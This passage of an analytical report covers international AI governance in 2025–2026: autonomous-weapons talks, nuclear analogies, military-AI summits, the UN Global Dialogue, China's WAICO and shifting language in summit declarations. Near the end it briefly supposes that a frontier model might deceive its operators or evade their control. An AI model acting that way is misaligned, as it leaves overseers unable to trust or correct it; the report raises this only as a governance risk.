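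Support for a treaty grew over the next two years. During the CCW's March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. That autumn 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The phrase also stayed in use, and organisers named a session after it at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. But there is no evidence that the phrase persuaded any government, and the use of drones in recent wars gave governments a more direct reason to change their minds.

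The decision came at a CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria and six other countries, including Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last night. A "protocol", which would have been legally binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three states were only to "elaborate" an instrument.

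Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) gives much the same account of the result. Governments gave themselves until 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". In Vienna a sympathetic host could write its own summary, while in Geneva one government could remove a verb that most of the others wanted. In March, the chair of the expert talks, Robert in den Bosch, had seen a risk that some states would pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed to reach agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026).

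### What the nuclear analogy transfers to AI

"Oppenheimer moment" is shorthand for a comparison that many researchers have developed at length. They pick a feature that AI shares with nuclear technology and argue that a remedy that dealt with that feature before could do so again, so the remedy they propose depends on the feature they pick. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI in this way. These works note that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to great-power rivalry and could do harm on a global scale.

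| Feature of nuclear technology | Claimed equivalent in AI | Remedy | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs need scarce material, such as enriched uranium | Training the largest models needs many advanced chips | Control who can buy the chips | Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a finished model can be copied |
| A state can divert civilian material to a weapon | A developer can train a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre | An inspection agency like the IAEA | Software changes quickly, and private companies build most of it |
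| Rivals can destroy each other | Rivals can sabotage each other's data centres | Deterrence | A government may not know which data centre to threaten |
| Reactors can have accidents | Models can fail in unexpected ways | Make the operator show in advance that risks are below a set limit | Nobody can yet measure many AI risks as precisely |

None of these comparisons covers a bank's biased lending software. The nuclear analogy directs attention to catastrophic risk because people think of a bomb as doing its damage all at once. That picture is incomplete even for nuclear technology, which also harmed uranium miners and people living near test sites more slowly.

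Critics have focused on the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors cannot weigh and seal software as they can uranium. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima they could see what the new weapon did.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even when the remedy does not transfer, because people can still learn from past failures. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A government will probably likewise refuse any AI scheme that makes a rival's lead permanent. Toby Ord draws a second warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, which Soviet spies penetrated despite heavy security. He concludes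 that an AI developer should not leave safety work until the last moment in the hope of keeping a long secret lead.

Hatz adds that precedents such as the Baruch Plan make bold proposals easier to raise. That is true, but the history of the bomb also helps supporters of a race, and an American commission has used it to call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Hatz's defence of the analogy is also a little too generous, because the analogy can hardly fail if both good and bad matches count as lessons. Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it probably under-represents people who see no value in the comparison.

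*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), one of the most detailed of these schemes, starts with national laws. Companies would have to notify their government before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations. At a later stage, they would also have to assess the risks before training. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, check that countries were applying them and eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would give governments a reason to join, because a country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

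Belfield describes one method that would let inspectors look for undeclared training runs without learning the content of a chip's work. They would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run.

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could train the best models with far less computing power or spread the training across many sites.

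The Baruch Plan's problem remains, however. Belfield would build on existing chip export controls, which the United States has used against China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, link such controls to a "zero-sum game mindset" and propose a system centred on the UN instead. Belfield also expected the AI summits to develop the agency's safeguards. Governments adopted none at the Paris and New Delhi summits, so the proposal no longer has the forum that was meant to prepare it.

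### One forum in three cities

The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Governments agreed on some of the first modern rules of war there in 1899 and 1907. In February 2023 the Dutch government chose the city for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The REAIM series is separate from the AI summits, which cover only civil uses. The texts from the first REAIM summit and its successors are not binding.

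| Site and date | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 countries at the close, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The first figure for A Coruña, which 85 countries attended, comes from a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The later figure is a count of the names in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

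The Hague's legal associations do not seem to have shaped the wording of the first text, which appears to lean on law less than the Seoul text does. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's summary describes the Hague text as a general call to give priority to responsible military AI, and the Seoul text as a set of principles on international law, human control and accountability. Governments also added a line in Seoul about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats discussing weapons will refer to the laws of war in any city, and later texts in a series tend to be more detailed.

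The REAIM texts also present the subject differently from the Vienna summary. The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) opens by stating that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", for example by protecting civilians, and then turns to risks. Its 20 principles cover matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command. An army can accept these and keep its autonomous weapons, which makes the American refusal more striking. Two weeks later the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so neither opposed all joint statements on AI. Military use was probably the obstacle, although the change of American president since Seoul also matters.

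The summit in The Hague had a lasting result for the city. The Dutch government used it to launch a global commission on military AI, and a research centre in the city runs its secretariat, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Dutch money and expertise explain this better than the city's reputation. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth REAIM summit.

### When a city's history reaches the text

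Organisers included Hiroshima's history in an AI text when they wanted to discuss weapons and their forum allowed it. Even then, it shaped only the appeal, because the Rome Call was already finished. In Vienna, the nuclear comparison stayed in the summary because the host had used it and also wrote the summary. The Hague's associations closely matched the REAIM summit's mandate, but the same forum covered law at least as fully when it met in Seoul.

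Even in the strongest case, the organisers' existing views may explain both the choice of Hiroshima and the wording of the appeal. The G7 code avoids this problem because the venue was chosen before generative AI was on the agenda. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced Hiroshima as the summit site in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he cannot have picked it with generative AI in mind. Apart from the city's name, nothing in the resulting code can be traced to Hiroshima's history.

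## Geneva and Shanghai: competition to host AI governance

In July 2026, officials from around the world met twice within a fortnight to discuss how to govern AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the week of 6 July. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The AI summit series, which is separate from both, comes to Geneva in June 2027.

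The competition between Geneva and Shanghai is mainly between forums rather than sites. A government that moves a discussion to another forum changes who may attend, how they decide, who employs the staff and whether work continues after the meeting.

| | UN Global Dialogue | AI summit series | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners taking part | Whoever the host invites | States that join by treaty; 38 founding members by November 2026 |
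| Decisions | Co-chairs summarise the discussion | Each government decides whether to endorse the declaration | Official announcements do not give the voting rules |
| Staff | UN officials | The host's civil servants | A headquarters in Shanghai |
| Permanence | Meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Hosts lined up until 2028 | Permanent once the treaty is in force |
| Main claim to legitimacy | Every state has a seat | National leaders and the main developers attend | Developing countries get a larger voice |

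These differences help explain why governments favour different forums. Developing countries hold most of the seats in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote regardless of wealth or computing power. This suits China, which presents itself as an ally of developing countries, much better than it suits the United States. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. In the summit series, by contrast, no majority can outvote the United States. When it refused to sign the Paris statement, the only direct consequence was its absence from the list of signatories.

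A permanent organisation gives its host a different advantage, because its staff work between meetings, writing the background papers and tracking what members promised. A summit host gives up that influence after a year, but WAICO's staff will stay in Shanghai.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the scientific panel in one resolution in August 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list that resolution among the UN's main steps towards a global framework. Like the AI summits, the Dialogue and the panel deal only with civil uses of AI.

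The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue alongside the AI for Good conference. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva, organises the conference with the Swiss government and more than 50 UN partners. AI for Good began in 2017 and set a new visitor record in 2026, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Holding the two events together saves small delegations a second journey and puts diplomats near engineers. It also places a discussion of rules beside an event whose name presents AI as a means of doing good. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers still used AI for Good to point out the technology's blind spots.

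Several thousand people from over 170 countries attended the Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is nearly twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although attending a discussion commits a government to even less than endorsing a text. Of the three forums, only the UN automatically gives a seat to countries outside the main AI initiatives.

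The clearest statement on human rights came from Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications. He spoke for about 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group promoting human rights online that Switzerland chaired in 2026. La Télé reports that he wanted AI to be "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, all of them present harms. The United States, a founding member of the coalition, had announced its withdrawal in January 2026, so Rösti was not speaking for it.

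Rösti also called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in the English wording of Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Such a process includes companies, researchers and civil society groups alongside governments, whereas a purely intergovernmental one has only states as members. The choice matters most for harms that governments cause themselves. For example, if police use facial recognition to identify protesters, the government has a seat in an intergovernmental forum but the protesters do not. Rösti added that the UN should set an example in its own practices, which implies that the coalition was not fully satisfied with them.

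That week António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed a UN pact to protect children from harm by AI, a narrower and more definite idea than most of what governments had put in summit declarations. The official outcome in New Delhi had not included child safety.

### What the scientific panel can do

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent their governments. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and present an annual report to the Dialogue. They can describe evidence but cannot recommend policies. For example, they could report how often facial recognition misidentifies people, but not recommend that police forces stop using it.

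Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has the same limit on recommendations. It is narrower in scope, covering only the risks of general-purpose models. The UN panel can also look at older and simpler systems, such as software that screens loan applications, and at the benefits of AI. Governments that consider the summit series too focused on catastrophe have a reason to prefer the UN panel, while those worried about loss of control may fear that the panel will give the subject only one chapter among many.

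Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that scientist-led bodies can have a strong depoliticising effect and build trust in evidence between rival countries. The American vote against the panel's membership weakens this argument. Governments had created the panel by consensus but split over its membership within six months. Chatham House also notes that the United States did not back the International AI Safety Report, so its objection is not only to the UN. Scientists from rival countries may still trust each other's findings, but a government that rejects the body is unlikely to act on its report.

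### Two rival accounts of the problem

At the Dialogue, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality in AI, according to Reuters reporting in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

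Each government described a problem that its own companies are well placed to solve. The United States described the danger as lost breakthroughs, which calls for leaving the leading developers alone, and most of those are American. China described it as inequality, which calls for cheap models that anyone can download, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. China had taken a similar position at Bletchley, where its vice-minister called for open-source sharing. Reuters summarised each country's position in a single sentence, which must leave a lot out, but neither summary mentions surveillance or loss of control.

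The two governments were also preparing their first official talks on AI since Donald Trump returned to office. Talks with one rival have an attraction for the United States, which rejected global governance outright in New Delhi, because the two governments can discuss the security of their most advanced models without 190 others taking part. Those others would have no say in the result, even if it affected them.

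### Switzerland's plans for 2027

In August 2026, the Swiss government set the direction of its 2027 summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It lists two priorities, which are the use of AI to drive innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and the conditions people need to develop and use AI reliably and responsibly. Like France and India, Switzerland also has a national aim, which is to bring its scientific, economic and diplomatic strengths into the discussion.

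Rösti had given a slightly different list in Geneva in July. He wanted everyone, including developing countries, to be able to take part in AI. He also wanted closer links between rule-makers, scientists, engineers and those who put AI to use. He said AI governance should be "operational".

None of these aims mentions catastrophic risk. Officials could place the testing of dangerous models under the second priority, but could equally fill it with privacy, fraud and bias. "Trust" is flexible enough that France used it in 2025 for a track combining cyberattacks, false information and discrimination. The motto therefore leaves most of the agenda open, and the programme and first draft of the declaration will be better evidence of what Switzerland wants.

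Human rights are less prominent in the published priorities than in Rösti's speech to the UN, perhaps because of the forum. In July he was speaking for governments that had already agreed on human rights, whereas a summit host needs China, the Gulf states and the United States to attend. Or the government may regard human rights as part of "responsible" use and may say so later.

The government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit. It will accept sponsorship but says sponsors will have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. This rule is useful because developers have become steadily more visible at these summits. As ICTjournal describes it, however, the rule does not cover exhibition stands or side events, where visitors to New Delhi saw most of the companies.

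Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the CERN laboratory near Geneva from 2016 to 2025, will direct the summit as the government's delegate. She will help choose the summit's themes, recruit prominent participants and support any projects that come out of it. Earlier hosts relied on entrepreneurs, diplomats and civil servants for this kind of work. The environment and communications ministry leads the preparations with the ministries for foreign affairs and for economic affairs, education and research.

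### Neutrality, humanitarian law and shared science

People associate Geneva with several ideas, and AI would look like a different problem under each. Neutrality suggests that the problem is mistrust between great powers and that the solution is a host that takes no side. Swiss officials already appeal to this idea. Katharina Frey, for example, linked the summit's plain name to it. A neutral host may find it easier to bring American and Chinese officials together, but it also has a reason to avoid discussing any harm that would embarrass either side.

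The Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war, and states accept them even towards their enemies. Applied to AI, this precedent would support a short list of protections that no government may drop, however intense the competition. But the AI summits have always excluded military uses, and the Swiss priorities do not mention humanitarian law. Geneva's reputation also did not help the states that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, since Russia and the United States blocked binding rules there.

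Gianotti's appointment suggests an approach based on shared science. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none could easily afford alone. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. A "CERN for AI" would treat concentrated knowledge and computing power as the problem and a jointly owned laboratory as the remedy. Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison in Paris in 2025 to promote European investment.

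The comparison with CERN is weaker than it looks. Particle physics has few immediate commercial uses, so governments gave up little by publishing the results, whereas the leading AI companies would lose their main advantage by publishing theirs. Politics also affects CERN. Under Gianotti, it ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

The Swiss government gave more ordinary reasons for choosing her, citing her experience of running a complex international scientific organisation and her network of contacts. She has also lived in Geneva for more than twenty years. The government's announced plans do not propose a joint laboratory, so the appointment is better evidence that Switzerland wants a competent organiser whom scientists respect.

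### A separate track for advanced AI

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit series into two tracks to settle its recurring argument about scope. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, which they define much as Britain defined frontier AI. Track 2 would consider how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society more widely.

The important difference between the tracks is who takes part. Governments would qualify for Track 1 by meeting published criteria, such as their country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its share of expert talent or its regulatory system. The leading AI companies would join as members or observers. The host and a steering committee of Track 1 members would invite a much wider group to Track 2.

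Velasco and colleagues would also take some decisions away from the host:

- Track 1 members would vote on bids to host, with some rotation between regions, two years in advance.
- The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" on a plan covering several years.
- A small permanent team would stay in place when the host changes.
- Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2 and keep the final say over what its summit produces.
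- Officials would hold technical meetings between the annual summits and coordinate with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes.

This plan would reduce the effect of a host's framing. France could still have held an Action Summit, but the other Track 1 members could have insisted on discussing the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised. Velasco and colleagues argue that a clear scope helps governments make progress, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. They worry that a broader agenda would draw the series into disputes over issues such as social media.

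The plan is less convincing on present harms. Bias and job losses would presumably go to Track 2, which would also cover the opportunities of AI and have a larger, less powerful membership. Delegates at Bletchley had a similar arrangement, with three roundtables on extreme risks and one for everything else. A biased system for allocating welfare benefits need not be an advanced model, so the people who could change it might never discuss it in Track 1.

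A small Track 1 would also have a legitimacy problem. Its members would choose the hosts and help decide who joins Track 2, so countries without leading developers would have little control over a series meant to address global dangers. The paper proposes regular engagement with the UN, which partly addresses this problem, but the UN would have no vote.

Switzerland has not adopted the plan. Its two priorities, the benefits of AI and the conditions for trusting it, resemble the subjects of the two tracks, but Switzerland has not announced separate membership for either. In practice, the series has moved towards longer planning. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are the hosts for 2026 to 2028, so they could coordinate now.

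### From a trade fair to a treaty

Shanghai has held its World AI Conference, a very large trade fair as well as a political event, every year since 2018. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and Xi Jinping was due to open it in person for the first time. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, along with 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of the Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). More than 400,000 people visited. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), the city's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the conference "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector".

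China had used the 2025 conference to publish a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covers data centres, open-source software, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, and it supports the UN's work on AI. The conference theme that year was "Global Solidarity in the AI Era". Three days earlier, the White House had issued its own plan, titled *Winning the Race*. China's theme suggested cooperation and the American title suggested victory, although China was competing too.

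At the same 2025 conference, on 26 July, China proposed WAICO. It moved quickly from there:

- On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement.
- On 30 and 31 July, eight more signed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam, as reported in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).
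- In early November, China became the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).
- On 18 November, Russia published its decision to accept the agreement, as the state news agency Sputnik reported in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

By then 38 countries were founding members, but the organisation was not yet running. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 曹 and 孙 (2026) quote foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying China would press ahead with getting it into operation. Signing such an agreement shows support, but states normally become bound only when they ratify or accept it.

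According to TNW's breakdown, the original 29 members were China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The United States, Canada and the members of the European Union were not included. China attracted more Western support for an earlier project of this kind, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose 57 founding members included Britain, France and Germany despite American objections. The bank offered them a share in contracts and lending decisions, while wealthy countries have less to gain from an organisation devoted mainly to helping poorer ones with AI. They also trust China less than they did in 2015.

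WAICO is still more than a club of China's allies. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that also work closely with Western governments, and Brazil sent its minister for management and innovation, Esther Dweck, to the signing. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the organisation as open to all sovereign states.

### Solidarity as a frame

The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access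 to AI technologies and services as another aim. Guterres's attendance at the ceremony lent WAICO some of the UN's prestige, but the organisation is not part of the UN.

Chinese officials and state media say the new organisation is needed because developing countries are excluded from AI governance. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, called the project a response to the Global South's call to "bridge the digital and intelligent divide". 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, says that governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation. In this frame, the exclusion comes from a system that rich countries dominate, and the remedy is a new organisation in which poorer countries are founders.

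The practical side of solidarity is capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and regulate AI. Guo said WAICO would concentrate on it. One programme might train officials in Laos to test a medical chatbot in Lao before hospitals use it, which would reduce a present harm. Another might install Chinese models and cloud services in Lao ministries and train staff to use nothing else. Both would count as capacity-building, but the second would leave the government more dependent as well as better equipped. In New Delhi, American officials offered developing countries a similar bargain based on American technology.

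An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had been making progress in South-East Asia by doing so. The word "portrays" is sceptical, but developing countries do want someone to speak up for them. Thirty-eight governments had joined within four months, and many of them had never taken part in the discussions about AI among a small group of rich countries.

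The solidarity frame leaves some room for safety. The word appears in WAICO's aims, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh credit China's recent governance documents with including guidelines for dealing with loss of control. Surveillance and censorship are harder to fit in. The frame treats the governments of developing countries as victims because their countries lack technology, which leaves little room for citizens whom those governments harm by using AI. WAICO's members are states, so nobody else has an automatic right to raise these harms.

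The plan for WAICO is also in tension with China's complaint about fragmentation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh share that complaint and propose a system centred on the UN, yet they also list the plan as a Chinese contribution to global governance. WAICO would be compatible with a UN-centred system if it trained people and passed its findings to the UN Dialogue. If it writes its own technical standards, developing countries may have to choose between those and other bodies' standards.

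### Do many forums help or hinder?

Critics can argue that having so many forums lets governments avoid hard questions. A government can praise cooperation in each forum while saying that the difficult subject belongs in another. The theory of forum shopping predicts this, and there are signs of it in AI. In 2023, Britain left bias and job losses to other forums. Military AI is a more serious case. The summit series and the UN Dialogue both exclude it, the talks on autonomous weapons have led only to further talks, and the separate summits on military AI have lost American and Chinese support. Every exclusion had a reason, but armies are already using AI and no forum has agreed binding rules for its military use.

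Chatham House makes the opposite case. It argues for "splintering to scale", in which smaller expert or regional meetings develop and test solutions before governments adopt the successful ones at larger gatherings. It expected the New Delhi summit to be too crowded to produce meaningful rules. Its examples of smaller efforts include work on technical standards for AI safety, a campaign to agree on "red lines" such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Chinese scientists also attend. It suggests that countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could champion the results.

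The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 714 policy documents by the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends that governments cooperate on specific areas of AI, where they can show practical results, without waiting for all of them to agree on broad principles. Policy documents can show where officials' stated interests overlap, but they are weaker evidence that governments would keep to an agreement.

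The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are at least one good example of an idea growing in this way. Velasco and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then built on the summit commitments. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2026. A practice that began at Anthropic became a legal duty within about two years, though through the European Union and California rather than a larger international forum.

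The frameworks spread easily because the leading developers could accept them and outsiders could check whether they existed. Rules on surveillance and military AI are harder to spread because they often restrict the governments that would have to adopt them. A small group can write an excellent rule here that the relevant states never adopt. Chatham House itself warns that many efforts will fail without support from Washington and Beijing, and that small forums may reproduce the inequalities of larger ones.

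The Montreal Protocol shows how an agreement among a small group of countries can grow into a large one. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first, but every UN member eventually joined. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' compliance costs. None of the AI forums combines rules with incentives like these. WAICO may come closest on incentives because it promises developing countries training and technology, but its published aims do not make that help conditional on any safety rule.

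## What changed between the summits and how much the hosts explain

Governments issued the four main declarations of the AI summit series over 27 months. In that time, the words "risk" and "safety" disappeared from the texts, and the number of endorsers roughly tripled. The hosts are an obvious explanation, since each one chose a title, a programme and a first draft, but the American government and the economic worries of several participants also changed.

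### Counting the words

The counts below are based on the copies published by the UK government, the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the Embassy of India in Belgrade. They exclude headings and separate lists of endorsers, and they include "risk-based" as a use of "risk". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

| Text | Words | "Risk" or "risks" | "Safety" | "Voluntary" |
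|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.7) | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 0 |
| Paris statement | 797 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.3) |
| New Delhi declaration | 891 | 0 | 0 | 10 (11.2) |

Word totals vary slightly depending on how hyphens and numbering are counted. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gives 799 words for the Paris text, which would not change the rates.

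The number of uses of "safety" falls across the four main declarations, from 12 to 8 to 4 to 0. But the Seoul Declaration is much shorter than the Bletchley one, and "safety" makes up a slightly larger share of its words. Leaders in Seoul also annexed a statement on safety research, which contains "safety" 14 times in about 430 words. With the annex included, Seoul has the highest rate of any summit, at about 20 uses per 1,000 words.

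The choice of Seoul text matters even more for "risk". The word appears at little more than a third of the Bletchley rate in the leaders' declaration, but at nearly four-fifths of it in the ministers' statement. The ministers' statement is arguably the better comparison, because 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries endorsed it, while only ten countries endorsed the leaders' text.

Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, describes New Delhi as the culmination of a gradual shift. The leaders' text fits that description, and a gradual shift would suggest a slow cause, such as fading fear of a new technology. The ministers' text suggests a sudden change instead, because governments were still writing about risk at length in May 2024 and had almost stopped by February 2025. During those nine months, the summit changed hosts and a new US president took office.

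Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The Paris statement uses "risk" only once, so the gap between Paris and New Delhi on that word means little. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement are in a sentence praising the earlier summits, and one use in the Seoul ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets".

Drafters can also drop a word and keep part of the idea. The New Delhi text uses "security" twice, both times about AI systems, while the Bletchley text uses it as a separate word only in "food security". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* treats the Indian phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust" as a sign that safety still played a part. Access was already a subject at Bletchley, where governments wrote about "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Counting the word "access" would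 hide this, because it appears six times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley one.

The use of "human rights" changed differently from the use of "risk". The phrase appears three times in the Bletchley text, once in the Seoul leaders' text, three times in the Paris text and not at all in the New Delhi one. France therefore cut the language of danger but kept the language of rights, which disappeared only under India. Describing the changes only as a move from safety to growth leaves out this difference.

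The Bletchley Declaration was just as non-binding as the Indian text, so the rise of "voluntary" does not show that commitments became weaker. Earlier hosts used softer phrases to leave governments free to decide for themselves. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The Indian drafters stated that freedom openly.

### Who endorsed which harms and remedies

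| Text | Endorsers | Main harms named | Main remedies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models; disinformation; bias and privacy | Shared evidence, safety testing, national policies based on risk |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Digital divides, and otherwise only a "broad range of risks" | Cooperation between safety institutes; compatible national rules |
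| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight; energy use | Risk thresholds, outside evaluation, low-power chips |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to information integrity | A public-interest platform; observatories for energy and jobs |
| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency in the embassy's copy | Unequal access; demand for energy and natural resources | A voluntary charter, shared tools, retraining, playbooks |

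Eight countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU endorsed all four main declarations. The arrival of new governments therefore cannot fully explain the change, because these nine participants accepted each declaration's description of the problem.

Endorsements are also weak evidence of a government's priorities. China endorsed the main declaration with the most uses of "risk" and the one with none, but neither of the Seoul texts. The United States endorsed every declaration except the Paris one. Neither country's choices match the amount of safety language in the texts, so each government was probably reacting to other features of the text or to the politics around it.

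### What no host changed

All the declarations are non-binding and rely heavily on voluntary action by developers. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". No host persuaded other governments to accept inspections, deadlines for national laws or penalties.

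No host put military AI into a declaration either. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts contain nothing on the subject. In Seoul, governments wrote about "commercially and publicly available" systems. In Paris, they mentioned humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, but only in a list of questions that deserved "global reflection".

Leaving out military uses is awkward for general-purpose models because soldiers and civilians can use the same model. Suppose a company sells a model to the public and builds a version with fewer safeguards for a defence ministry. The Seoul ministers promised frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which would cover the public version but not the ministry's. Yet either version might deceive its operators or evade their control. The ministers' passage on weapons covered only non-state actors, so it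 left out how AI might help a state's own weapons programme.

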